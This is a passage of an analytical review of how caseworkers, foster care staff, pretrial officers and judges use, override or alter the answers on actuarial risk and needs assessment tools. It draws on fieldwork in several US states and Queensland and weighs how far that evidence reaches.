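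This is strategic data entry, and the evidence for it is stronger here than in Virginia, where Riley quotes only one officer who tried out different answers. But Bosk relied on workers' own accounts and did not compare completed forms with case files. William estimated that he disagreed with the risk form in 60 per cent of his cases, while Matt rarely disagreed with it, so it is hard to say how many families' scores these workers changed.

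Bosk found that the workers who adjusted their answers were more likely to be white men or people with long experience. She suggests that these workers felt more entitled to rely on their own judgement, and that black workers may have followed the rules more closely because they expected more scrutiny. The pattern is tentative because the sample included only six white men. Workers who expected more scrutiny also had more reason to hide changed answers from a researcher.

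### Workers who accept the score

The other 24 workers in State A felt bound by the score, and 11 of them disliked this. One, whom Bosk calls Lila, went through the form three times because she thought the result was too severe, but refused to "fudge it". Another, Angela, investigated a father who had hit his child and left a bruise. She expected a moderate score, but his new wife's history with the agency raised it, and he went on the registry. Angela checked whether she had clicked the wrong button and then accepted the result.

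The remaining 13 welcomed the restrictions. A worker called LaTonya liked being able to tell parents that a computer had set the category, because then they couldn't accuse her of acting on a personal dislike. That explanation may have protected her from blame, but it was only partly true, since the computer had used her answers.

Workers who wouldn't change the score could influence the outcome in another way. The risk level affected a family only if the investigation confirmed abuse or neglect, and that decision rested largely with the worker and a supervisor. Angela had enough evidence to confirm neglect by a single mother of five who had left a violent husband, but recommended closing the case. The children were sleeping on mattresses on the floor, and Angela got them five beds.

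Keisha, another worker who trusted the risk form, went much further. She found a home with rubbish piled five feet high, where the family could no longer get into the bedrooms. She had grounds to confirm neglect but didn't know where the two children would go. With her supervisor's permission she kept the investigation open for six months and helped the mother clean the home.

State A's policy had moved discretion to an earlier decision, much as Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools do. A researcher who checked only Keisha's risk forms would have found that she followed the rules exactly. Keisha may have saved this family from separation, but another family in the same condition could have lost its children because its investigator was less patient or had no time.

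### A form that confirms the decision

State B also required workers to complete the risk form, but did not tell them what to do with the result. When Bosk asked how they handled a neglect case, most described visits, interviews, reports and other paperwork without mentioning the form. Many completed it only when opening, closing or transferring a case. One worker said nobody could sign off a case on the computer without it, and described it as "something I think managers need".

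A low score didn't necessarily end the agency's involvement. An investigator called Felicia said about half of her open cases were low risk. Supervisors rarely questioned a score. One supervisor, Agnes, said the forms for deciding whether a child could return home were "more like a confirmation", and that workers sometimes completed them only because they were due.

Completing the risk form after deciding is the weakest kind of after-the-fact justification. The worker adds a score to a file that already contains a decision, but may never cite the score or care whether it agrees with the decision. The practice is also an example of decoupling.

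The difference between the states helps explain why workers alter answers. In State B, Felicia could keep a case open regardless of the score, so she had no need to change it. In State A, Matt could not set the score aside, because the rest of the case depended on it. A low rate of altered answers may therefore mean only that the score has little effect.

Some staff in State B did use the forms. Two workers said the risk form helped them decide whether to continue with a case, and a supervisor called Natasha turned to it when she thought a worker was reacting emotionally. Bosk also saw a manager tell two investigators to use it when they could not decide whether to open a complicated case. Even Rob, an investigator in State A who called the form "an extremely poor tool", had recently relied on it for a borderline case. As in Allegheny, workers were most willing to consider the score when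 they were unsure.

### What workers should do when they disagree

The Children's Research Center tells agencies that the forms do not make decisions. It says workers should compare the result with the family's perspective and their own judgement and, if these differ, talk until they reach a resolution. But it doesn't explain how much a worker's knowledge of a family should count against a high score. Megan Feely, Bosk's later co-author, makes this point in *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a UConn Today article about their work. She argues that workers can weigh one observation against another, but the risk form gives them "a hard number", with no guidance on how to combine it with what they have seen.

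Workers in State A could click on a question on the form to read its official definition, or look it up on their phones, though some never did. But the definitions could not settle every case. One worker, Justine, described a mother who drank one night and failed to put her children first, then seemed willing to do so two days later. Justine had to give a single answer on the form about whether the mother put her children's needs first.

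Supervisors could also enforce the score more strictly than State A's rules required. Dorothy told her supervisor that a case should not be opened, because she did not think the mother needed that much help. The supervisor went through the form with her, found no mistakes and told her, "you have to rely on your system." Officially, the score was supposed to determine the category only after the investigator had confirmed abuse or neglect, but the supervisor used it to decide whether to open the case at all.

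Some workers who thought a supervisor was keeping a case open unfairly cited a favourable score instead of challenging the supervisor's judgement directly, and Bosk found that this often worked. In State B, workers were more likely to settle a difficult case by talking to a supervisor or consulting the agency's medical, legal and psychological experts.

### Why workers distrusted the form

The workers who adjusted their answers in State A thought doing so was part of being a professional. William called child protection "much more of an art than it is a science". He believed it would be wrong to let an inaccurate form determine what happened to a family. His criticism of the questions was often persuasive. One question asked whether a parent took the incident less seriously than the agency did, and the answer could depend on how well the parent and the investigator got on. But if workers'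 opinions affect the answers, that is also a reason to doubt William's own judgement, which the form was supposed to check.

Managers and courts added to the pressure. An investigator in State B said managers expected staff to meet 85 per cent of their monthly targets and that missing one could lead to a written reprimand. He complained that paperwork left him less time with families. Someone in his position might complete the risk form quickly to satisfy a manager, even if he didn't object to risk scores.

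In State A, a worker called Casey had to file a court petition about a mother of three because the mother's risk score was so high. The mother had a history of domestic violence and mental health problems, but she had accepted counselling and other help and was trying to find her own home. Casey planned to ask the court to dismiss the case. She thought workers should be able to lower scores as well as raise them.

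Workers complained most that the form treated some facts too simply. It counted earlier reports even if investigators had found no abuse, so a hostile neighbour or former partner could raise a family's score by calling repeatedly. Investigators told Bosk that between half and 80 per cent of their cases came from clearly false reports with a personal motive, and that almost half of those families still scored high. These are rough estimates, and investigators may remember malicious reports especially well.

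The form also added two points if a parent had been abused or neglected as a child. Bosk cites studies in which 18 to 40 per cent of abused children later became abusive parents. That could justify some extra points, but most parents with this history do not mistreat their own children, and the form had no question about whether they had received treatment.

Casey objected that a mother should be judged on her actions, not on "the things that happened to her". Her argument is stronger against the registry than against the score. A mother's childhood may help to predict whether she will need support, even though it isn't her fault, but it is a poor reason to bar her from working with children. State A used the same score to assign extra help and to place mothers on the registry, so the help came with punishment. In one of Bosk's cases, a mother of four went on the registry mainly because of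 abuse she had suffered and her child's mental health problems, and she lost her job.

Bosk argues that the one-way override probably leads agencies to overestimate risk and intervene in too many families. This is plausible because workers can correct a score only when they think it is too low. But interviews can't show how often it happens. For that, Bosk would need to know what later happened to families whose workers thought the score was too high, because some of those workers would have been wrong.

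### Is the checklist or its implementation at fault?

Defenders of Structured Decision Making can reply that these agencies used it badly, and that workers who complete the form late or choose answers to suit themselves need better training and closer supervision. The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse, which reviews child welfare programmes, says the system makes decisions more consistent and valid "when effectively implemented". More than 100 studies have also found that statistical predictions outperform professional judgement.

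State A is a difficult case for this argument. It had computerised the form, written detailed definitions, trained workers extensively and tied decisions to the score. In *The Goldilocks Problem* (2017), a conference paper, Bosk writes that this strict approach largely succeeded in standardising procedures. But about two thirds of the workers were dissatisfied, and almost a third adjusted their answers or completed the form to fit decisions they had already made. More training would probably not have changed what Matt did, because he understood the form well enough to get the result he wanted.

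The defenders have a better case in State B. The agency never explained how the score should affect a decision, supervisors seldom discussed it, and workers had folders full of other assessment forms. Clearer rules and fewer forms might have helped. The defenders could also say that neither state followed the developer's advice, since State A left too little room for professional judgement and State B took too little notice of the score.

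Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, trace the variation to state policy and to a conflict within the tool, which combines statistical prediction with professional judgement but offers very little guidance on reconciling them. They reject the idea that individual workers are mainly at fault. Their explanation accounts well for the contrast between the states, but less well for the differences within State A, where Matt changed his answers and Lila, working under the same rules, refused to.

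Studies of predictive accuracy do not settle the argument either. *Strengthening the integration of actuarial risk assessment with clinical judgment* points out that comparing a tool's predictions with a professional's leaves out how the tool influences the professional's thinking. A formula may predict better than William does and still make little difference to families if he is the one who fills in the answers.

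A fairer test of the defenders' claim would need an agency that gives workers a score and clear instructions for departing from it. Workers could lower a risk level as well as raise it, with a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Bosk also suggests written reflections on the case and regular reviews of workers' judgements. The Larimer trial gives some reason for optimism, because teams there benefited from a score and were free to disagree with it.

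Letting workers lower scores openly would put on record some of the lenient decisions they now make by changing answers. But confident workers might use the option more than others. If Bosk's tentative pattern is right, a family's chance of a lower score could still depend on whether its investigator was an experienced white man or a new black woman.

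## Foster care workers who use a needs score to set payments

The child protection workers Bosk interviewed changed answers to keep parents off a registry. Workers at a foster care agency in Wisconsin changed ratings to get more money for foster parents. The ratings describe how much care a foster child needs, and the state uses them to set payments. Unlike a risk score, the resulting needs score describes a child's present problems and strengths rather than predicting a bad outcome.

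Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues studied the agency from August 2019 to March 2020 for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021). The agency is a private non-profit that the state pays to manage cases after investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. It served about 900 families and 1,300 children. Devansh Saxena, then a computer scientist at Marquette University, observed 55 team meetings, including 15 planning meetings at the start of a case and 40 later discussions about finding the child a permanent home. He then interviewed 20 staff for 45 minutes to an hour each.

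### How a description of a child became a payment

In the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a worker rates a child from 0 to 3 on a long list of items such as anxiety, sleep, school attendance and self-harm. According to Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, its designers wanted to give everyone involved with a child a shared description for planning services, not to measure a quantity or predict an outcome.

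Wisconsin needed a way to set foster care payments. A 2009 budget paper from the Wisconsin Legislature provided $250,000 to adapt the state's case software for formal needs assessments and new rate setting. Two years later, a rule-making notice from the Legislature called for monthly rates that matched the child's needs and the foster home's certification level. The state's Department of Children and Families chose the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool to measure those needs.

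Wisconsin DCF's *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) describes three calculations that the software makes from the ratings. One recommends a level of care, from an ordinary foster home to a residential centre. Another indicates whether the child should see a mental health professional. The third sets a supplement to the foster parents' basic payment by adding up certain items rated 2 or 3 and multiplying the total by a dollar amount. The payment can therefore go up if a worker rates a child's problem 2 instead of 1.

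The supplement matters because the basic payment is low. In 2026 the basic rate was $495 a month for a child aged 5 to 11, and Wisconsin DCF's *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) acknowledges that raising a child costs more than the basic rate. With supplements, the monthly total can reach $2,000.

Suppose a foster mother takes in a nine-year-old boy, and each qualifying item adds $50 a month to her payment. (The $50 is invented, and the example leaves out a separate amount for the level of care.) The boy settles down over the year, but his worker leaves his ratings unchanged.

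| Assessment | Items his behaviour justifies | Payment on those items | Items the worker records | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 8 | $895 | 8 | $895 |
| After six months | 5 | $745 | 8 | $895 |
| After a year | 3 | $645 | 8 | $895 |

### Why a worker raises the ratings

The worker has to repeat the assessment at least every six months, so honest ratings would cost this foster mother $250 a month by the end of the year. A supervisor told Saxena that foster parents who took children to therapy and helped them to cope were "punished" when the children improved. The state's guide partly addresses this problem by requiring workers to rate the underlying need even if a child is doing well, as long as the child is doing well only because of support that has to continue. But when a child has recovered, the supplement falls, even if the foster parents have come to depend on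 it.

Foster parents are also the main source of the ratings. Workers are supposed to gather information from others who know the child, such as teachers, but staff said that heavy caseloads left time only for the foster parents. Staff also said that some foster parents exaggerated a child's problems. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child would demand the same for the next one.

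The worker has little reason to resist. Good foster homes are scarce, and if foster parents give notice, the worker has to find another home and the child has to move again. Repeated moves make it harder for children to form lasting relationships. A supervisor with 30 years' experience had seen foster parents give notice because they could no longer afford to support a child. A few higher ratings might prevent this, with no downside for the worker. Two data specialists said that workers' annual performance reviews depended partly on submitting the assessments on time, which rewarded speed over accuracy.

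In 18 of the 20 interviews, staff recognised that caseworkers were manipulating the ratings to raise payments. New workers learned how from colleagues. Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the manipulation, and a programme director rejected the word "gaming", saying that staff bent every policy to make it work for people. Others were unhappy, including a supervisor who said, "Children are being exploited for payment."

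Saxena and Guha prefer the term "repair work", meaning the extra work of fixing problems that a tool has caused. The term fits better when a worker saves a good placement than when a worker gives in to a foster parent's demands. Staff told the researchers about both, and said that a minority of foster parents took in several children and ran foster care like a business.

Workers could also raise a payment without changing the ratings, by asking for an "exceptional" payment on top of the supplement to cover costs such as transport or school activities. Saxena and colleagues report this option, although they describe manipulation as the only way for workers to regain control over the payment. Changing the ratings was quicker, because an exceptional payment needed a supervisor's approval and extra time. One supervisor said that workers seldom thought of asking for one until the day before the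 assessment was due.

Some of the changes may have been close to what the rules allowed. A permanency consultant, who helps plan where children will live long term, described a child who had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season. One foster parent had to give up work each time. The ratings normally cover the previous 30 days, so staff raised them before the crisis came. The 2023 guide lets workers include earlier events if this is in the child's interest, so under it they could probably have counted the previous winter's crisis openly. However, the guide is later than the 2021 study's fieldwork, so staff may have had different instructions then.

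Staff also altered ratings to fit the homes available. If the software recommended a residential centre and none had room, they changed the ratings until it recommended a group home or foster home. These workers wanted a lower score, unlike those trying to increase a payment. The state now lets agencies place a child below the recommended level if they document the exception and show what extra support the child will get. Unlike altered ratings, an exception keeps the child's needs on record for whoever plans the support.

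### What the altered ratings do to the child's record

A therapist reading the nine-year-old's file would see eight serious problems at every assessment and might conclude that a year of help had achieved nothing. The agency's clinical therapist said staff compared ratings over time and made decisions if they saw no improvement. In the boy's case, they might stop a therapy that was working or move him from a home where he was happy.

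Altered ratings can also send a child to therapy for a problem he does not have. A case manager described a therapist who asked a child why he was so sad. The child replied, "I'm not sad." The agency then pays for unnecessary sessions, and adults keep telling the child that something is wrong with him.

Even accurate ratings can mislead when staff use them to track progress. The clinical therapist explained that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy because they have begun to face what happened to them. Rising ratings might therefore be a good sign, but the ratings alone don't show why they rose.

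The data specialists had seen cases in which payments kept rising, although officials had expected better care to reduce costs over time. Some of those children may really have got worse. Agency staff could not easily check, because they had to enter all their data in the state's system but could not download it to examine their own practices.

The researchers did not compare ratings with independent clinical assessments, and foster parents usually negotiated payments with workers and supervisors outside the larger team meetings, so the number of incorrect records is unknown. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, because the researchers wanted experienced staff and most case managers leave within two years. They interviewed no foster parents, so the claims about exaggeration come from one side. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For example, 80 per cent of the interviewees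 is given as 16 people in one place and 18 in another.

The 2023 paper describes a two-year ethnography with 80 meetings, but it does not independently confirm the 2021 paper, because its 20 interviewees have the same jobs and years of experience as those in the earlier one. It does cite an older study of CANS that found an incentive to record too few problems. Caseworkers were less likely than therapists to identify mental health needs, because caseworkers who identified a need had to find services and make appointments, while therapists earned money by treating it. Ratings could therefore be too low as well as too high, so subtracting a few points from each would not correct them.

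### Washington forms that did not match the case notes

A researcher needs a second account of the same family to see how far a form can differ from what the caseworker who filled it in knows. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, found such accounts in data from an earlier study of 2,000 child protection cases in Washington State. Caseworkers there had rated risks to a child from 0 to 5 on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. They had also written notes about each family, which the earlier researchers had converted into numbers.

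Saxena and colleagues counted two kinds of mismatch for items that appeared in both the notes and the form. The table's middle column shows how often the form recorded "no risk" in cases where the notes showed a risk. The last column shows how often the form recorded a moderate to high risk in cases where the notes showed none.

| Item | Risk in notes, none on form | No risk in notes, risk on form |
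|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

For example, in about 32 of every 100 cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. For most items, risks were more likely to be missing from the form than from the notes. The large exception was the child's inability to protect himself or herself.

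The same caseworker usually filled in the form and wrote the notes, and either account could be right, so these percentages are not error rates. A worker might record serious sexual abuse on the form, then write in the notes that the child was no longer at risk because the mother had taken steps to protect her. The worker might also have written the notes later, when circumstances had changed or memories had faded. Or the form may have had no good place to record what the worker thought important.

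The comparison shows that forms and notes can differ widely even when the tool sets no foster care payments, so an auditor who found a similar gap in Wisconsin could not assume that workers had changed the ratings for money. It doesn't show that anyone altered a form on purpose, and it can't confirm what Saxena heard in Wisconsin because the workers, state and tool were different.

Saxena and colleagues also found that the parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the items on the Washington form that best predicted its overall risk rating. Each step towards poorer cooperation was associated with about 52 per cent higher odds of a worse overall rating. Only the caseworker rates this item, so, like the question William criticised in Bosk's study, it may reflect how well the caseworker and parent get on, even without deliberate manipulation.

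### Who repurposed the score?

Wisconsin repurposed CANS, a tool for describing children, to set payments and recommend placements. Its workers then used the payment formula to keep children in good homes, and sometimes to avoid arguments with foster parents.

The evidence for what the state did is much stronger than the evidence for what workers did, because the state's own published documents contain the payment formula. The evidence about workers comes mainly from interviews. The interviews are fairly convincing evidence that manipulation happened, since so many staff acknowledged a practice that reflected badly on their agency, but they cannot show how often it happened or how much money was involved.

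Linking payments to needs can be reasonable. One supervisor argued that difficult children take much more time and energy, and that without some measure of this, their foster parents might be paid no more than anyone else. *Improving Outcomes for Children and Families in California’s Foster Care System* (2024), from California's social services department, proposes a payment structure that uses the same assessment. The problem in Wisconsin arose because one set of ratings both described the child and set the payment, and the person entering them depended on the foster parents' goodwill.

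How staff treated two other tools at the agency supports this explanation over a general dislike of scores. Staff resented a checklist for signs of sex trafficking, which required them to refer a child to a specialist team if they ticked enough boxes. But one supervisor described making a referral that "felt very odd", even though she could have avoided it by leaving a box unticked. Staff liked a tool the agency had developed itself, which teams used to discuss a child's trauma and relationships and score seven areas. The agency's leaders had refused to combine these scores into a single number because they thought people were more likely to manipulate a single measure. However, that tool also came with training and expert support, so the lack of a link to payments may not be the only reason it worked better.

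The state could use its own records to test whether payments distort the ratings. It requires the assessment for all children in foster care, but foster parents with the lowest level of certification receive a flat rate with no supplement. If payments do distort the ratings, recorded needs should fall more slowly in homes that can receive a supplement than in homes that can't. The comparison would have to account for differences between the children, because those with greater needs usually go to the more highly certified homes.

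## What the cases share, where they differ and how far the evidence reaches

Foster care workers in Wisconsin changed children's ratings because a formula used the ratings to set payments. Judges in Pennsylvania had little reason to care about a note on a sentencing form, and most ignored it. The table compares these two cases with the other six.

| Setting | Who acts | Practice | When | Record left | Main reason given |
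|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midsized American court | Judges, prosecutors, court staff | Foot-dragging, data obfuscation | Before and after scoring | Little or none | Fear of deskilling and surveillance |
| Pennsylvania sentencing | Judges | Ignoring the note | Before sentencing | None | Note useless or unfamiliar |
| Four bail courts | Judges | Citing the score selectively | During the hearing | Remarks in open court | Missing facts, serious charges, public pressure |
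| New Jersey detention hearings | Prosecutors, defence lawyers | Defending or attacking the score | During the hearing | Arguments and appeals | Winning the case |
| Virginia pretrial agencies | Pretrial officers | Overrides, strategic data entry | Before the hearing | Overrides yes, changed answers no | Missing context, fear of blame |
| Allegheny hotline | Screeners, supervisors | Overrides | Before deciding whether to investigate | Written reason for overriding a label | Missing context, focus on present safety |
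| Child protection in Queensland and two American states | Caseworkers | Strategic data entry, late completion | After deciding | Final answers only | Professional judgement, crude questions |
| Wisconsin foster care | Caseworkers | Strategic data entry | At each reassessment | Final ratings only | Keeping good foster homes |

### Who can disagree openly

Judges can openly ignore a score because the decision is legally theirs, so they have no need to change the answers used to calculate it.

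A Virginia pretrial officer has less authority and closer supervision. Riley describes officers as having conflicting duties, because they must look out for defendants' wellbeing and also report their misdeeds to the court. The state agency that often funds their work has a 15 per cent limit on overrides. An officer's decision that a defendant's odd jobs amount to employment does not count towards that limit.

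Rank matters less than this contrast suggests. Caseworkers had the same rank in both states Bosk studied, but changing answers was a feature of the state where the score was largely binding.

To change answers, workers also need access to the data. Allegheny's screeners felt watched too, but they supplied few of the answers, so a worker who disagreed with a high-risk label usually had to ask a supervisor for an override or accept it. Staff are therefore most likely to change answers when they control the data and can't openly avoid the consequences of the score.

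Blame affects judges, pretrial officers and caseworkers in different ways. A judge takes the blame for a release that goes wrong, a pretrial officer can leave that risk to the judge, and a caseworker can tell an angry parent that the computer chose the category. In the courts, fear of blame mostly makes people more cautious. In Wisconsin, the most visible failure was a foster parent giving notice, and workers raised ratings to prevent it.

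These incentives don't determine what any one person does. Almost a third of the workers in Bosk's stricter state adjusted their answers to fit their decisions, while the rest accepted the score under the same rules. The cases also differ in their tools, laws and researchers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of monitoring or rank.

### Which reasons recur

The most common complaint is that the tool leaves something out, and even people who liked the tools said so. Bail judges mentioned guns, Virginia officers mentioned a first-time defendant accused of arson, and Allegheny's screeners knew about a father who was in jail.

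*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges, offers a formula that helps show when the complaint is justified. A tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and charges. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the tool lacks and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. A judge who departs from the score because of U may improve on it, while one who reacts to ε will probably do worse. Both may sincerely tell an interviewer that they considered the context.

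Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found signs of this difference among 62 judges. Judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses hardly help predict misconduct.

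Distrust of the tools is also widespread, but it does not reliably predict how people use them. Some Pennsylvania judges ignored the state's tool while praising risk assessment in general. Screeners in Allegheny sometimes followed a score they distrusted, and New Jersey defence lawyers defended a favourable score whatever they thought of the formula.

Professional identity matters most to people who see their work as a matter of judgement. Pennsylvania judges and some of the experienced caseworkers Bosk studied spoke similarly about skills that a form could not replace. The child welfare teams in Douglas County showed no such concern.

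Fear of blame depends more on the setting. It was strong among bail judges and pretrial officers, who deal with releases that can end up in the news. Esthappan found that judges in the two counties where bail reform had become a political issue worried more about how the public would see their use of scores. The Pennsylvania judges had less to fear from a tool that only suggested getting more information. Other reasons are specific to a single arrangement, such as Wisconsin's foster care payments or the registry that could lead to a parent losing a job.

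*What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020), a survey, gives a rather different picture of judges' concerns. It first reviews earlier research, which had mixed results. In one study, only 21 per cent of Canadian judges wanted pre-sentence reports to include the result of a standardised tool. In another, 48 per cent of American judges said they routinely used tools when deciding what should happen to an offender. Jonnson and Viljoen knew of only three studies in which judges explained their views in their own words.

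The researchers then surveyed 170 judges, nearly all of them American. Most thought tools were useful, but about half wanted to give them less weight than clinical opinion. Ninety-four of the judges answered an open question about the tools' advantages and drawbacks. The advantage they mentioned most often was more information (33 comments). Their main worries were about validity (31), bias (27) and treating everyone alike (20). Another 12 comments were about limits on judges' discretion.

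Jonnson and Viljoen sorted these answers into 12 categories, none of which concerns blame, elections or newspapers. The judges may still have had such fears, since the question was about tools and not the pressures of the job. This suggests that a survey about a tool's quality can miss a reason that judges readily discuss in a longer interview about their work.

### When departing from the score helps or harms

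When officials depart from a risk tool, their decisions can become more lenient or harsher, even within one state. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of risk assessment tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Pruss summarises later findings from both states. Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations for black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release. Virginia judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but they also spared many young people the longer sentences that following the tool would have produced.

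It is harder to tell whether the departures were accurate. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues compared real bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Judge Garcia's decisions about the crack cocaine and the extended magazine, which Esthappan describes, follow the same pattern.

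This finding gives judges a reason to doubt their instincts about charges, but judges can still do better than a tool. In another study covered by the review, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment. The recommendations produced more false alarms than the judges did and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often, so a defendant in that court could gain from a judge who disregarded the tool.

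Officials have the best case for departing from a score when they know a specific fact that the tool missed, that bears on the outcome, and that someone else can check. The jailed father in Allegheny is an example, as is the disputed pending charge in New Jersey, which the lawyers could argue about in court. The case is weaker when a pretrial officer recommends detention because of how a release would look, since this protects the officer and the judge learns nothing from it about the defendant.

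In child welfare, a decision that spares a parent may leave a child in danger. A decision can also help someone now and harm them later, as when inflated ratings in Wisconsin preserve a child's placement but mislead the child's therapist. An exceptional payment would avoid that harm.

### How far to trust the fieldwork

Nearly all of this research depends on people who agreed to talk. In Pennsylvania, 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached gave an interview, while Esthappan interviewed 44 per cent of the bail judges in the four courts. Surveys also depend on who agrees to take part. Only 9.2 per cent of the judges Jonnson and Viljoen invited responded, and more than a third of the final sample came from Michigan.

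Volunteers can distort the findings in either direction. Pruss's sample probably included too many judges interested in risk assessment. Bosk's caseworkers may have volunteered because they had grievances, which would make dissatisfaction look more common than it was. Riley began with places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and these may have been more willing than others to examine their own practices.

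A more serious difficulty is that people may not know why they made a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. If judges still decide in this way, some of the reasons they give interviewers for rejecting a score may be after-the-fact justifications.

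Observation showed that one Allegheny screener's account was mistaken, and it supported Judge Garcia's. But the researchers could make only a few such checks, and they couldn't observe judges' reasoning directly.

The small samples limit claims about how common a reason or practice is more than claims that it exists. Pruss stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new information, which is a reasonable way to find out what reasons exist. In the two largest counties, the answers were already repeating by the third interview. Thirteen of the 15 judges did not regularly consult the tool, but even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true figure among all judges could plausibly be anywhere between about 60 and 98 per cent. One Virginia officer tries out different answers, which proves that the practice exists but is almost no evidence of how often it happens.

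The researchers also have commitments. Pruss campaigns against this kind of technology, and Robson hopes that lawyers will help to dismantle unjust systems. One of Riley's funders, the MacArthur Foundation, also ran the grant programme from which she chose her first sites. On the other side, members of the team that developed Allegheny's tool helped to write one of the most favourable evaluations of it. Findings that a researcher did not want or expect therefore deserve particular attention. Esthappan, for example, first assumed that judges would either welcome the scores or dismiss them, but abandoned that assumption when the same judges did both. Another example is Pruss's report that some judges favoured other risk tools.

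Most of the evidence is American. Many American judges have to win elections, counties run their own agencies, and cash bail gives judges an option that many other countries hardly use. A judge with a secure civil service career might worry less about the local newspaper. The Queensland caseworkers completed their forms late, much as some American workers did, so that practice is not peculiar to the United States. But evidence from one Australian state is not enough to show which of the other findings would hold elsewhere.

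### What records and experiments add

Unlike interviews, administrative records can show how often staff override a recommendation, whether they do so more often for one racial group, and whether suspiciously many people score just below a cutoff. In Pennsylvania, these records supported the judges' accounts.

Records are much less useful for deciding whether an override was right. Researchers can see whether a released defendant missed court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying courts that assigned cases to judges at random. The behavior of defendants released by a lenient judge gives some idea of how similar defendants jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. The method doesn't work for people whom every judge would jail. It also doesn't show whether a judge jailed someone because of the predicted risk or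 for another reason.

Some practices, such as trying out different answers or completing a form after the decision, leave no trace that researchers would recognise unless they already knew about the practice. Fieldworkers discovered these practices by asking about particular cases and watching people work, and researchers could then look for signs of them in the records.

Experiments provide the best evidence of whether scores change decisions. The first randomised field trial with judges (n = 1,891) tested the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who received its recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but errors did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without it. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a score influenced judges' decisions.

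Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower rates of incarceration after courts adopted risk assessment tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, an incarceration rate of 50 per cent would fall to about 39 per cent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

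Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically for their review, most of the studies they cover are American, and their reference list includes none of the court fieldwork by Brayne and Christin, Pruss, Riley, Esthappan or Robson. They name judges' reasons for overriding scores as one of the main open questions. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* also reports that few studies had examined why judges might not follow the tools. The fieldwork suggests several possible reasons, but it can't show how much each contributes to the small average effect.

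A small average effect can also result from larger effects that cancel each other out, for example if a tool makes judges more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others. The average can also depend on which decision researchers measure. Jonnson and Viljoen gave 139 judges a description of an adolescent who had admitted a theft. The description listed either many risk factors or few, and either included a tool's risk rating or did not mention a tool.

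For the high-risk adolescent, 96 per cent of judges recommended an intensive programme when they saw the rating, compared with 79 per cent when they didn't. Their recommendations were also more consistent when they saw it. The rating made little difference to whether they wanted to place him in custody or a group home, and it had no clear effect on decisions about the low-risk adolescent. The samples were small, and the difference in programme recommendations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full analysis (p = 0.062). The judges could also read the high-risk adolescent's risk factors themselves, so the rating may have added little to what they had already guessed.

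These court results do not invalidate the more favourable Larimer trial in child welfare, because a bail judge with five minutes and a few pages of records has less to gain from a summary than a team reviewing a long family history.

### Better tools or no tools

One response to this evidence is to improve the tools and the rules that govern them. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan point out that criminal justice has no detailed regulations on what an assessment should contain, how experts should review it or how courts should check its use. They recommend presenting risk information more clearly and giving officials more structure for making decisions with it. The fieldwork suggests that agencies could also let caseworkers lower a risk level openly, keep foster care payments separate from clinical ratings, and ask judges what they need before designing another form.

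Some encouraging evidence supports this approach. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had an AUC, a measure of accuracy, of between 0.64 and 0.73. This means that if you picked one person who had the bad outcome and one who did not, the tool would give the first a higher score about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Policy Research Associates' *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessments* summarises a systematic review in which most of the evidence showed no harsher treatment of minorities, and more than a third of the articles found that tools had reduced existing disparities. Better algorithms might do more. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that theirs could cut pretrial misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

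But the simulation assumed that courts would follow the algorithm, and the fieldwork gives good reasons to doubt this. Closer oversight would not easily solve the problem either, since staff still changed answers under both the binding scores in Bosk's stricter state and Virginia's limit on overrides.

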